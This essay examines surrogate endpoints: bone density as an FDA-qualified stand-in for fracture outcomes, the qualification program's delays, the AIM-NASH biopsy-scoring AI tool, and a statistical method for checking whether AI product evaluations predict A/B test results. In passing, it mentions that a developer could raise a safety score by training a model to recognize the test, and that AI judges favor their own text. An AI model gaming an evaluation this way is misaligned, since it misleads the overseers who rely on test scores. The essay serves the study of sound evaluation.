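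The threshold depends on the slope of the line and the width of the band, which is why it is highest for the hip. Eastell and colleagues cite equivalent figures for other surrogates, such as a fall of 7.4 millimeters of mercury in systolic blood pressure for stroke. They also calculated higher thresholds for larger benefits, such as a density effect of 3.0 points to predict at least 30 percent fewer spine fractures.

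Suppose a company tests a new drug for two years. Hip density rises by 3.2 percent on the drug and falls by 1.5 percent on placebo, so the effect is 4.7 points. That exceeds every threshold in the table, and by the stricter ones it predicts at least 50 percent fewer spine fractures, 20 percent fewer hip fractures and 10 percent fewer fractures outside the spine. Zoledronic acid, a real drug, had almost the same effect on density in one of its trials, 4.69 points, and reduced those fractures by 68, 41 and 25 percent. The match is encouraging, though the researchers had used this trial to draw the line.

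Suppose a second drug raises density by 0.4 percent while density on placebo falls by 0.8 percent. The effect is 1.2 percentage points, below every threshold. The drug may still prevent fractures, and the line may even predict that it does. But the band includes results with no benefit, so the company would have to count fractures to find out.

A drug's effect on bone density can also be large enough to predict fewer fractures of one kind but not another. Raloxifene's effect of 2.0 points was large enough for spine fractures but too small for hip fractures. In its trial, spine fractures fell by 43 percent.

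### Testing the threshold on other trials

Eastell and colleagues checked whether drugs that passed a threshold had reduced fractures. They examined each combination of a trial and a fracture type in which the drug had passed and the trial had enough fractures to detect a benefit. In the trials used to set the thresholds, 27 of 28 combinations showed a significant reduction, but this was a weak test because the same data had produced the thresholds. In published trials that had not been used to set them, 10 of 11 combinations showed a reduction.

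The exception in the first group was a low dose of intravenous ibandronate, which raised bone density by 2.4 points without significantly reducing spine fractures. Eastell and colleagues suggest that this result was due to chance, or that the dose suppressed bone breakdown only intermittently.

Fluoride was the exception among the outside trials. One miss in eleven would be tolerable if the drug had merely failed to prevent fractures, but fluoride tripled them. This harm could not have been predicted from the statistics, because the density gain was well above the threshold. Eastell and colleagues also left out trials of another drug, strontium ranelate, because strontium enters the bone mineral and makes scans overstate bone density.

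They reply that other tests would catch such a drug today. Most osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down or build bone, while fluoride altered the mineral directly. Before a large trial, a company must now test whether bone formed under the drug has normal strength. RAPS reported that FDA guidance generally calls for these studies in two animal species. I find this reply convincing for fluoride, but it means density is a safe surrogate only alongside a separate check on how the drug works. AI evaluations would need a similar check, because a developer could raise a safety score by training a model to recognize the test.

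It is harder to tell whether the line holds for new kinds of drug. Of the 22 placebo-controlled trials that Vilaca and colleagues analyzed in 2025, 17 tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Companies are now more interested in drugs that build bone, which can raise density faster. There were too few trials of bone-building drugs to analyze separately, so Vilaca and colleagues compared the line for all drugs with the line for the 17 trials alone. At 24 months, R-squared for spine fractures was 0.73 for all drugs and 0.78 for only those that slow breakdown. For clinical fractures it was 0.71 and 0.65, and the threshold changed only from 2.04 to 2.07 points.

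The paper overstates its evidence when it concludes that density predicts fractures regardless of how a drug works. Only two trials of other kinds of drug had 24-month density results, one of teriparatide and one of odanacatib, and removing two points from a graph of about 15 seldom moves the line much. Both points did fall on the line, which is better evidence, but only for those two drugs.

The researchers also added three trials in which patients took a bone-building drug and then one that slows bone breakdown. In one of these trials, the comparison group took a standard drug instead of placebo, which matters because doctors increasingly consider it unethical to give placebo to women at high risk. The three trials fitted the earlier pattern, though the team judged this by comparing graphs. *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* (Dufault, Thompson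 and colleagues, 2026) used repeated random sampling to test the proposal for future trials, and the result supported it.

### Harms that density cannot show

Bone density correctly predicted that odanacatib would prevent fractures. The drug raised hip density by 4.56 points, and in a trial of more than 16,000 women it cut hip fractures by 48 percent and spine fractures by 54 percent. Merck, the manufacturer, still abandoned it because a later analysis of the trial found an increased risk of stroke.

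A trial of 1,000 women would probably have shown the gain in density without revealing the strokes. SABRE's statistics concern only whether a drug prevents fractures, not whether it causes other harm. The FDA can ask for more safety data, but collecting it would reduce the savings from a smaller trial.

### Three submissions to the FDA

The project approached the FDA in 2016, before Congress wrote qualification into law, and then moved into the new system. IFP dates the project's first submission to 2018, but FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016) quotes the FDA's reply to a letter of intent from 2016. The stages below follow the FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020).

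| Submission | Contents | FDA's target for review | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | The tool, the need for it, the proposed context of use and the scientific rationale | 3 months | First letter in 2016 |
| Qualification plan | Existing data, gaps in knowledge, and plans for collecting and analyzing data | 6 months | FDA acceptance in 2022 |
| Full qualification package | Study protocols and reports, results, analysis code and, in most cases, data on individual patients | 10 months | Submission in August 2023, decision in December 2025 |

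A committee of senior agency scientists decides the outcome of each stage. If it refuses a letter or plan, the applicant can revise and resubmit it but can't move on until the committee accepts it. At the last stage, the FDA decides whether to qualify the tool, which it can do for a use other than the one proposed.

At the plan stage, the FDA and the applicant agree on what evidence would be enough. The FDA asks for the statistical methods in a separate document so that reviewers can object before the applicant does the analysis. But SABRE had published its main results by 2020, two years before the FDA accepted its plan, so the agency was partly reviewing methods whose results it could already read.

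The targets are less demanding than they look, because they cover only the time after the FDA has checked that a submission is complete, and the agency sets no deadline for that check. SABRE submitted its full package in August 2023, and the FDA declared it reviewable in March 2024, according to UCSF's *Planning for biomarker qualification, implementation and dissemination for BMD* (2024), the summary of a grant to Black's team. The FDA then promised a ruling within ten months (ASBMR, 2024) but took 21. Other projects in the program have also waited well past the targets.

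In July 2025, while the review was still running, the FDA allowed the company Entera Bio to use bone density as the endpoint of its final-stage trial. IFP complains that such private agreements defeat the purpose of a public program. The rules always allow a company to negotiate the use of an unqualified tool, but a company that can get its own permission sooner has even less reason to help pay for a qualification that every company can use.

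Section 507 requires a public record of each project, which grows as the project progresses. The record includes the applicant's name and the proposed context of use, and withdrawn projects stay on the website. When the FDA qualifies a tool, it adds its own scientific reviews. The template for the FDA's *Biomarker Full Qualification Package* includes an advance acknowledgment of this by the applicant. The record offers far more than the table of surrogate endpoints, because an outsider can see what a measure is for and why the FDA accepted it.

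### What the FDA qualified, and what it left out

The FDA (2025) defines the tool as "percentage change from baseline at 24 months in total hip BMD assessed by DXA". Developers can use it instead of counting fractures when they assess experimental treatments for "post-menopausal women with osteoporosis at risk for fracture" in phase 3 trials, the large final trials before approval. *Osteoporosis Drug Development Boosted By New Bone Mineral Density Surrogate Endpoint* (Sutter, 2026) reports that the change in density can support regular approval because it is now a validated surrogate.

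The wording excludes men, people whose osteoporosis comes from steroid drugs, bone density at the spine, and measurements taken at 12 or 18 months. The evidence supports the longer wait, since R-squared fell to 0.59 for spine fractures and 0.27 for hip fractures when Vilaca and colleagues used 12-month measurements in their 2024 analysis. The FDA's qualification therefore doesn't cover the trials shorter than 18 months that IFP hopes for.

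The most important omission from the announced use is a minimum change in density, although thresholds had been discussed from the start. In its reply to the 2016 letter, the FDA suggested there might be a threshold above which it would accept that a drug reduces fractures. The applicants proposed a minimum, with 3 percent as an example, and argued that the chance of a true reduction in fractures should be much higher than 95 percent, perhaps as high as 99.9 percent. Their early results suggested that reaching that level of certainty would take a gain of more than 4 or 5 points, well above the published thresholds.

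Without a minimum gain, the second drug in the example above could fit the announced use. Its gain of 1.2 points might be statistically significant in a trial of ordinary size, but it would be too small to predict a reduction in any type of fracture. FDA reviewers would have to decide how much gain is enough for each drug, a negotiation that qualification was supposed to spare companies. The announcement also does not specify which fractures a drug's label could mention, even though the threshold for hip fractures is more than twice that for spine fractures.

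In other respects the FDA went further than the applicants had first asked. The early proposal used density to predict only hip fractures and other fractures outside the spine. A company would still have had to show in a trial that its drug reduced spine fractures, and the proposal provided for accelerated approval followed by confirmation. The FDA dropped both conditions from the use it qualified.

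### The table has not caught up

In late November 2026, eleven months after the decision, the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints still didn't list bone density for postmenopausal women. For them, it listed new spine fractures visible on X-ray, which the agency treats as a surrogate because many cause no symptoms. The table listed bone density only for men and for osteoporosis caused by steroids, with a note that a company must first show fewer spine fractures in postmenopausal women.

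The table also includes surrogates that the FDA expects to accept in future, so even if no company has yet won approval for a drug under the new rule, that doesn't explain the gap. A developer who consulted only the table would plan a trial many times larger than the FDA now requires.

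## The qualification program's record, an AI tool it qualified, and proposals for tiers

The FDA qualified three biomarkers in the last two months of 2025, including bone density. It had qualified none since 2018, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*, and the three brought its total to 11 by February 2026.

In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) counted the projects in the FDA's public database on July 1, 2025. They work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants Congress to reform the program. The FDA had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight. Half of the 61 were still at the first stage, the letter of intent, and only five proposed a surrogate endpoint. According to the group's summary of the study, *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, all eight qualified projects had gone through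 the procedure that predated the 21st Century Cures Act. The process that Congress created through the Act in December 2016 took almost nine years to produce its first qualification.

Most of the other 53 projects were still open, and only four had ended in withdrawal or rescission, so the time each step takes is better evidence of trouble than these counts. The medians below come from the summary and from Friends of Cancer Research's later white paper, *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026).

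| Step | Who does the work | FDA target | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the letter of intent | FDA | 3 months | 6 months |
| The same review, for projects accepted since the FDA's 2020 guidance | FDA | 3 months | 13.4 months |
| Preparing the qualification plan | Applicant | None | 32 months (47 for surrogate endpoints) |
| Review of the qualification plan | FDA | 6 months | 14 months |

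AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* pointed out that the figure for surrogates is based on only four projects. The overall medians add up to roughly 52 months before an applicant can submit its full evidence, and the applicant's own work takes 32 of those months. The program would therefore still be slow even if the FDA worked faster.

Most of the successes are also narrower than bone density. Five of the 11 are safety biomarkers, such as glutamate dehydrogenase, a liver enzyme that leaks into the blood. Doctors usually detect liver damage from a drug by a rise in other enzymes called transaminases, but injured muscle raises those too. FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Outline of suggested Content Elements* (2026) includes glutamate dehydrogenase's context of use as a model. That context of use covers trial participants whose transaminases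 are high because of muscle damage, and it requires the usual liver tests alongside the new test. It also includes a warning that nobody has studied the marker in people who already have liver disease.

### Why so few projects finish

In Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, John Stone, who helped develop the Cures Act as a congressional aide, blames the program's disappointing record partly on its public design, which lets competitors use what one company has paid for. Early versions of the bill also contained a private pathway, which industry preferred but the FDA opposed for lack of resources. Stone thinks industry lost interest once the bill no longer included it. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI, added that universities and small technology companies don't want to publish the details of tools they hope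 to sell. Companies that write AI evaluations have another reason for secrecy, because a test loses value once developers can train their models on its questions.

Drug companies can also get a biomarker accepted for a single drug, as Entera Bio did with bone density. This route follows the drug's own schedule and keeps the data private. AgencyIQ reported that Lowell Zeta, an FDA deputy commissioner, acknowledged that larger companies often choose it. The company may then never share its evidence, especially if the drug fails, and the next company has to start again.

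Another problem is that qualification has neither dedicated fees nor deadlines set in law. Drug companies pay the FDA user fees, and in return the agency commits to deadlines for reviewing their applications, so reviewers have reason to review those applications first. FDA staff told patient and consumer groups in December 2025 that qualification projects stall when staff shortages leave no suitable expert free. It can also be unclear which part of the agency should review an AI tool. Fakhouri described submissions that went to the center for medical devices, which eventually sent them back to the center for drugs.

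Friends of Cancer Research offers a fourth explanation, that companies doubt FDA reviewers will honor a qualification when a drug application arrives. If reviewers ask for the evidence again, qualification has saved nothing. The evidence for this explanation is weak, consisting mostly of what companies told the group. *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a preliminary policy roadmap from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy dated July 2026, reports regulators' caution in response that two reviews may reach different conclusions because the disease, drug or stakes differ, not because reviewers are inconsistent.

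Better evidence comes from another branch of the same program, which qualifies questionnaires and other assessments of how patients feel and function. Friends of Cancer Research cites analyses showing that drug developers rarely use these qualified tools as the main measure in a trial, and that drug labels seldom mention them. Qualifying a tool therefore does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Reviewers could be resisting the tools, or companies could be never trying them.

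Applicants probably also take longer because they are unsure what evidence the FDA requires. Michael Montalto, who helped take an AI tool through the program, complained of long gaps between stages and of "not really understanding what the agency would accept for validation". If his experience is typical, applicants spend some of the 32 months they take on their plans guessing what the FDA wants.

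### The FDA's reply

Sekar and Siegel, writing for the FDA, replied to Collins and colleagues in the same journal. According to Friends of Cancer Research, the two described efforts to improve the program's operations and its communication with applicants, and acknowledged that limited resources and competing priorities can affect review times.

The agency's 2026 outline for letters of intent refers applicants to a list of common mistakes in writing a context of use, and limits each letter to one context of use in no more than 500 characters. Applicants must supply a timeline for the whole project and identify anything it depends on, such as another organization's data. They can ask for a meeting before they submit the letter. Such meetings are not new, since the developer of the AI tool described below had one in January 2020.

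These changes could prevent some weak or confused applications, but they do not add reviewers or bind the FDA to a deadline. The outline also shows how easily a context of use can change when it is restated. It gives the population for bone density as "post-menopausal women at risk for osteoporotic fracture", but the FDA's announcement of the qualification limited it to women with osteoporosis. Read literally, the outline's version would let a company enroll women who do not have the disease.

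### AIM-NASH, an AI system that reads biopsies

On December 8, 2025, the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified an AI drug development tool for the first time. The tool, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. MASH can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer and death. Doctors used to call the disease NASH, and the tool's developer, PathAI, now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist.

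In these trials, a pathologist looks at a thin slice of liver under a microscope and grades four features. The pathologist scores fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 each, ballooning (swelling of liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis). Pathologists often disagree, especially about inflammation and ballooning, and the same pathologist may grade the same slide differently on another day. This inconsistency can hide a drug's effect.

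The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how the system works. PathAI trained one neural network to label each feature on a scanned slide, using about 500,000 small image patches that pathologists had marked up. It trained a second network to turn the pattern of labels into scores, using scores from ten expert liver pathologists as examples. The company tested the system on slides kept out of training, against pass marks set in advance. It then locked the software and began the validation studies.

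Most of these studies followed one design, in which PathAI collected three sets of scores for the same biopsies:

- A panel supplied the reference score. Two pathologists read each slide and a third settled any disagreement, as is common in MASH trials.
- Individual pathologists read the slides without the software.
- AIM-NASH supplied the last set, either on its own or, in the final study, with a pathologist checking its output.

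The researchers then used a statistic called weighted kappa to measure how closely each of the other two sets agreed with the panel. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighting makes large errors count for more than small ones. For example, if the panel judges the scarring to be stage 3, a reading of stage 0 lowers kappa more than a reading of stage 2.

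| Feature | Final study: AIM-NASH with a pathologist, compared with individual pathologists |
|---|---|
| Scarring | Non-inferior |
| Fat | Non-inferior |
| Inflammation | Superior |
| Ballooning | Superior |

"Non-inferior" means that the tool's agreement with the panel was not worse than the individual pathologists' by more than a preset margin. The tool did best on the two features that pathologists find hardest to grade consistently. PathAI also submitted published work in which the tool was used to rescore several finished trials, and EMA concluded that this made the results clearer without introducing bias.

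EMA calls the final study a "clinical validation" because it tested the tool under the conditions of its intended use. By the FDA-NIH working group's definitions, it was closer to analytical validation, because it tested whether software and pathologist together could reproduce an expert panel's reading of a slide. PathAI did not have to show that a better biopsy score leads to fewer cases of liver failure, because drug developers already used these scores in trials. The study also treated the panel's readings as correct, so if expert pathologists share a bias, software trained on their scores could inherit it and still do well.

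AI developers often use one model to grade another model's answers, and they could validate such a grader in the same way, by comparing its marks with those of a panel of experts. Agreement would be a good reason to let the automated grader replace some human graders, but it would not be evidence that the test predicts anything about how people will use the model.

### The pathologist's job, and two agencies' wording

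PathAI first sought a more ambitious use for its model. The title of its original application, the *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, described the model's scores as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint", but both agencies qualified the model as an aid to a pathologist instead.

EMA's context of use allows one central pathologist to use AIM-NASH in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials to select patients and to assess primary or secondary outcomes that depend on biopsies. The pathologist must first confirm that the sample is good enough to read and look for any other notable findings, then accept or reject each score. The slides must be scanned with an Aperio AT2. According to the FDA, the pathologist reviews the whole slide as well as the software's output, and remains fully responsible for the final interpretation.

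Trials could save time this way, because one pathologist with the software could do work that now takes two or three. But a busy pathologist might approve the software's scores without much thought. PathAI's final study tested the pathologist and the software together, so it would have captured some of this effect, though pathologists may take more care in a validation study than in their ordinary work.

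The two agencies relied on much the same kind of evidence but described it differently. EMA concluded that the tool was superior for two features. In its announcement, the FDA said only that readings made with AIM-NASH were similar to those of individual pathologists when each was compared with expert consensus. EMA was quicker. It received the final submission in June 2023, held a seven-week public consultation from December 2024, and adopted its opinion in February 2025. The FDA's decision came about nine months later, though PathAI had sent the agency its first letter of intent in April 2020.

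### When the software changes

EMA's qualification covers AIM-NASH only in its locked state. If PathAI makes a major change, such as retraining the model on a substantial amount of new data, it will have to produce new validation data and may have to seek qualification again. EMA encourages PathAI to improve the tool but had no procedure for amending a qualification when it issued the opinion.

For now, any company that uses a modified version must therefore document even minor changes in its own drug application. This brings back some of the repeated review that qualification is meant to avoid. EMA foresaw that a series of major changes could make review inside a drug application impractical, and advised companies to discuss such cases with it before applying.

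A blood enzyme stays the same while the tests for it improve, so regulators can keep their evidence about the enzyme and check only the new test. Pathologists also defined the scale AIM-NASH uses long before the software existed, so the meaning of its scores doesn't depend on the software. Many AI evaluations have no such independent scale. If the people who run a benchmark change the questions, the software around the model or the automated grader, they may change what the score means as well as its accuracy. The systems being tested also change every few months, and both agencies took much longer than that to review AIM-NASH.

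### The proposal for four tiers

In June 2026 Friends of Cancer Research presented a plan for the FDA to recognize partial evidence in four tiers as it accumulates. The plan would replace what the group calls an "all-or-nothing" decision under section 507, in which an applicant receives no formal recognition until the FDA has approved the complete package.

| Tier | Evidence | What it would permit |
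|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The method measures the biomarker accurately and repeatably | Collecting data in trials, exploratory endpoints, feasibility studies |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | Early clinical evidence that the marker is biologically plausible and relevant | Exploratory analyses and decisions about further research |
| 3. Development qualification | Clinical evidence of an association with the outcome | Lower-risk uses, such as selecting patients, across drug programs; higher-risk uses, such as reasonably likely surrogates, within specific programs |
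| 4. Full qualification | Strong analytical and clinical evidence, judged partly by its consistency across studies or populations | Any use within the context of use, in any program, including as a surrogate endpoint |

An applicant could enter at whichever tier its evidence supported. Within a tier, the FDA would ask for more evidence if the marker was new or if an error would do more harm.

The best argument for the plan is that different organizations produce different parts of the evidence. A software company can show that its tool reads slides accurately, but the patients it would need to follow may be at a hospital network that has no software. Rasika Kalamegham of the drug company Genentech told a briefing that tiers would let each contributor do its part and leave the rest for the next, according to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification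 Utility*. Fakhouri had already suggested a simpler version, in which the FDA would qualify a measurement method once and each drug developer would supply the clinical validation for its own disease.

Tier 1 would also make software changes easier to handle. Friends of Cancer Research proposes that when a measuring technology changes, its developer must repeat the analytical validation but could still rely on the clinical evidence for the marker. The group also wants applicants to be able to agree with the FDA in advance on planned extensions of a context of use, as medical device makers already can for planned product changes.

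The FDA cannot adopt the tiers unless Congress amends Section 507, which defines qualification as a single decision on a full package and sets out the three submissions that lead to it. The agency could make some of the group's other proposed changes now, such as publishing its questions to applicants and the applicants' answers, or explaining what evidence would widen an existing context of use.

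The working group that wrote the plan would gain from it. Ten of its 19 members work for drug companies, four of them for Amgen. One more works for PathAI and another for the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry trade group. Montalto, now at Amgen, was PathAI's chief scientific officer. The members know the program's delays firsthand, but none of them is from the FDA or an insurer. Someone from either might have asked harder questions about what a low tier would lead doctors and investors to believe.

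### Would people read an early tier as approval?

Developers already read a listing in the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints as acceptance. They would be more tempted to read a tier that way, because a tier would be a more formal judgment. For example, an accurate counter of premature heartbeats would deserve tier 1, and a company could truthfully advertise it as validated under an FDA program, even though suppressing those beats with drugs killed patients.

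Friends of Cancer Research tries to prevent this by specifying permitted uses for each tier and stating that a tier 1 tool would not have FDA approval or clearance as a medical device. But the group also describes tier 2 as a signal of "scientific credibility". Small companies presumably want to show investors and customers such a signal, so some of the plan's appeal depends on people reading the early tiers as a kind of endorsement.

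Reasonably likely surrogates appear in both tier 3 and tier 4, so "full qualification" would not mean that a surrogate was validated. A reader would need to know both the tier and the type of surrogate to judge how good the evidence was.

The group also proposes that a marker's earlier use in an accelerated approval should support placing it in tier 3. This would support placing dystrophin there despite its poor confirmatory results. A past FDA decision shows that the agency once found the evidence sufficient, but it doesn't add to that evidence.

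Montalto compared the tiers to accelerated approval, but the comparison leaves out that system's main protection, the confirmatory trial. Under the proposal, a marker could stay in a tier indefinitely, with no deadline for collecting the missing evidence.

These objections are to the design of the tiers, not to the idea of having them. The FDA already gives informal signals, such as letters of support and remarks in private meetings, but outsiders can't easily judge how much to rely on them. A public tier with its evidence attached would be better if each entry listed the decisions it could not support and expired after a fixed period without new data. A regulator that graded AI evaluations would need the same precautions, because developers have an obvious interest in describing a test that measures something reliably as one that shows their model is safe.

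### What the user-fee talks produced

Reformers hoped that money for qualification would come from the next renewal of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), the law that authorizes the fees. Congress renews it every five years, based on a letter in which the FDA states what it will do in return for the money. In January 2026 industry negotiators proposed wording on drug development tools, including biomarker qualification, and the FDA agreed to it two days later. In June, after the talks had ended but before the wording was public, Pink Sheet still expected the program to get a boost.

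The proposed letter came out in August. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions biomarker qualification once, in a list of earlier initiatives whose lessons the FDA will integrate into routine review. Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports the main changes but doesn't mention the program. BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026) lists continued support for regulatory science, in general terms, and a reduction in base funding. None of the three describes dedicated money or binding deadlines for qualification.

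The program could still gain indirectly. The letter would reserve funds to hire and keep drug review staff, aiming to restore fiscal year 2025 staffing levels, and some of those staff are the experts whose absence delays qualification. But the letter would also make it easier for companies to discuss new methods in ordinary meetings about their own drugs, a private route that already draws them away from the public program.

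The FDA took comments on the letter until October 16, 2026, and must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The current law expires on September 30, 2027. Congress could use the renewal bill to amend section 507 and create the tiers.

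## Testing whether product evaluations predict A/B test results

Companies with AI products already have the kind of data that the bone density team spent years collecting. When engineers change a customer-support agent, for instance by rewriting its instructions, they can measure the effect in two ways. In an offline evaluation, they run the old and new versions on a set of tasks, without users, and score the answers. In an A/B test, they run a randomized trial, assigning real users to one version or the other and comparing what the users do. A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can check whether changes that raised evaluation scores also improved results for users.

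*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains how to test whether product evaluations predict A/B test results, and how to use the findings to decide when a company can release a change without an A/B test. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, takes trial-level surrogacy from medical statistics and treats each product change as a trial.

### Four claims about an evaluation

A developer who calls an evaluation valid may mean any of four things.

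| Claim | What it means | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level validity | The score for an answer matches a person's judgment of it | People and an AI judge grade the same answers |
| Cross-system validity | The evaluation ranks different systems as people would | Benchmark scores compared with people's preferences |
| Unit-level surrogacy | Within one trial, the score accounts for the whole effect on the outcome | Score and outcome measured on the same users |
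| Trial-level surrogacy | Across many changes, effects on the score predict effects on users | A record of past changes with both effects |

Most published evidence concerns the first two. For example, *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025) reports that ranking recommender systems by an AI judge's labels gave much the same order as ranking them by human labels, with a rank agreement of 0.87 out of 1. Such a judge can distinguish good systems from bad ones, but that doesn't establish whether a small improvement to one of those systems would lead people to buy more.

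Agreement with human graders also doesn't show that a change is safe to release. Suppose an AI judge agrees with expert graders about every reply a support agent writes. Engineers make the replies more thorough, and both the judge and the experts give higher marks. But customers stop reading the longer replies and phone the company instead. Releasing the change was a mistake even though the judge's scores were accurate. In the FDA's terms, the judge had passed only analytical validation.

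*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports results from a related task. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, showed AI judges screenshots of two versions of a web page and asked which had won an A/B test. Across 330 tests, the main judge's picks matched the actual winners with a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other far more, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Fifteen human experts also agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.53, but picked winners no better than chance. The judges and the experts apparently shared beliefs about what ought to work.

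Unit-level surrogacy is the hardest of Ross Prentice's conditions to meet. Schultzberg proves that even when it holds in every trial, the score can be useless for predicting the result of the next one. Suppose each change raises the score by one or two points and, independently, raises or lowers the user outcome by one point. The score can still account for the whole effect within each trial, because the relation between score and outcome can be positive in one trial and negative in another. For a new change, a higher score would then predict the user outcome no better than chance.

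### Removing the noise from past results

A company first collects past changes of one kind, such as rewrites of an agent's instructions. For each change, it records the effect on the evaluation score and the effect on users in the A/B test. It then estimates how strongly the first effect predicts the second.

Both numbers are estimates, since an evaluation has a limited number of tasks and an A/B test a limited number of users. This noise scatters the points and makes the relation look weaker than it is. Schultzberg illustrates the loss with an invented support agent. The true effects on its evaluation have a variance of 4 across changes, in squared percentage points, and measurement noise adds 1. So 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, of the variation that the company sees is real. The effects on users are much smaller. Their true variance is 0.09 and the noise in a typical A/B test is also 0.09, so only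 0.5 of the visible variation is real. If the true R-squared is 0.6, the company will observe

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and may throw away a useful evaluation.

An analyst can correct for the noise by estimating its average variance from the experiments' standard errors and subtracting that from the observed variance of each effect. The covariance between the two effects needs no correction as long as their errors are independent. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average and the corrected one 0.03 too high, though a single corrected estimate could easily be off by 0.17.

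The errors in the evaluation score and the A/B result are not independent if the company scores the same user sessions that its A/B test measures. If those sessions happened to include many easy customers, both results would rise. In one simulation with strongly related errors, the estimated R-squared was 0.98 when the true value was 0.6.

### Deciding on one new change

The company can use the corrected record to decide whether to ship, reject or A/B test a new change. It first sets a limit, say 10 percent, on the risk of being wrong about whether a change helps users. It ships a change if, given the evaluation result, there is at most a 10 percent chance that the change doesn't help users. It rejects a change if there is at most a 10 percent chance that it would help. It runs an A/B test on every other change.

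Suppose a new version of the support agent scores 2 percentage points higher on the evaluation. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a transfer to a person or a second contact within seven days. On average, past changes raised the evaluation score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points.

The covariance of the two true effects is the square root of 0.6 × 4 × 0.09, which is 0.465. Dividing it by the total variance of the measured evaluation effect, 4 + 1 = 5, gives 0.093. This is the extra gain in solved problems that each extra point on the evaluation predicts. So

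predicted user effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.189 points

The variance in user effects that the evaluation leaves unexplained is 0.09 − 0.465²/5 = 0.0468, so the standard deviation is 0.216 points. The prediction is therefore 0.88 standard deviations above zero. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as Schultzberg assumes, the true effect has about a 19 percent chance of being zero or worse. That exceeds the limit, so the change needs an A/B test. The same calculation gives clearer answers for larger effects.

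| Effect on the evaluation | Predicted effect on users | Risk of a wrong sign | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% if shipped | Ship |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% if shipped | A/B test |
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 4% if rejected | Reject |

The rule is to ship a change above +2.94 points and reject it below −3.02. Schultzberg calls the upper figure a surrogate threshold effect, a term also used for bone density, though here the figure limits the risk for a single change to 10 percent.

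With an R-squared of 0.6, the company ships 14 percent of changes under the rule, rejects 6 percent and sends the other 80 percent to an A/B test. If the R-squared were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 1.85 points and the company could ship the 2-point change, but more than half of all changes would still need a test.

These figures also assume that the company knows the true averages and variances, which a real company has to estimate. When the risk limit was 5 percent, one in five simulated records with 100 past changes produced a rule that broke the limit, compared with 6 percent of those with 400.

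### Which past changes count

Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the new change comes from the same population as the old ones. Mixing different kinds of change can create a misleading correlation between the score and the outcome. If one kind tends to raise both and another tends to lower both, R-squared can be 0.81 in the combined data even though it is zero within each kind.

A second simulation covered two kinds of change that companies do mix in practice: rewritten instructions, with an R-squared of 0.72, and replaced models, with an R-squared of 0.02. Combining them gave 0.27, which describes neither. When the combined rule was used to decide which replaced models to ship, 10.6 percent of those shipped failed to help users, against a limit of 5 percent. An evaluation's context of use should therefore include the type of change, as many rows of the FDA's table include the type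 of drug. Schultzberg describes comparing benchmark scores across whole models as the extreme case of this mixing, because models differ far more from one another than a product does before and after an update.

Many companies also have incomplete records, because they run A/B tests only on changes that already did well on an evaluation. This selection can make the evaluation look more predictive than it is. It narrows the range of test results, sometimes leaving less variation than the noise that the analyst subtracts, and the corrected R-squared can then come out as 1 when the true value is 0.6. A company can fix the estimate if it knows the exact rule it used to select changes.

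### How an AI judge can reverse the result

Adding tasks to an evaluation reduces random noise but not a judge's bias. Suppose the old support agent truly solves 63 percent of the evaluation's tasks and the new one 65 percent. An AI judge correctly labels 90 percent of good answers and 95 percent of bad ones. If these rates hold for both agents, the measured gain shrinks from 2 points to 1.7. This does no harm, because past effects shrink in the same proportion.

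Now suppose the judge passes only 87 percent of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. Overall, it passes 58.55 percent of the old version's answers and 58.30 percent of the new one's. A real gain of 2 points therefore appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more tasks would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct the judge's bias.

One documented cause of such a difference is that AI models tend to favor text they wrote themselves. This bias could easily affect a company that replaces the model behind its product. Averaging the judge's agreement with people over both versions can hide the problem. Schultzberg proposes having people label a sample of answers from each version separately, then correcting the judge's result or at least bounding the error.

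### Why the rule needs random audits

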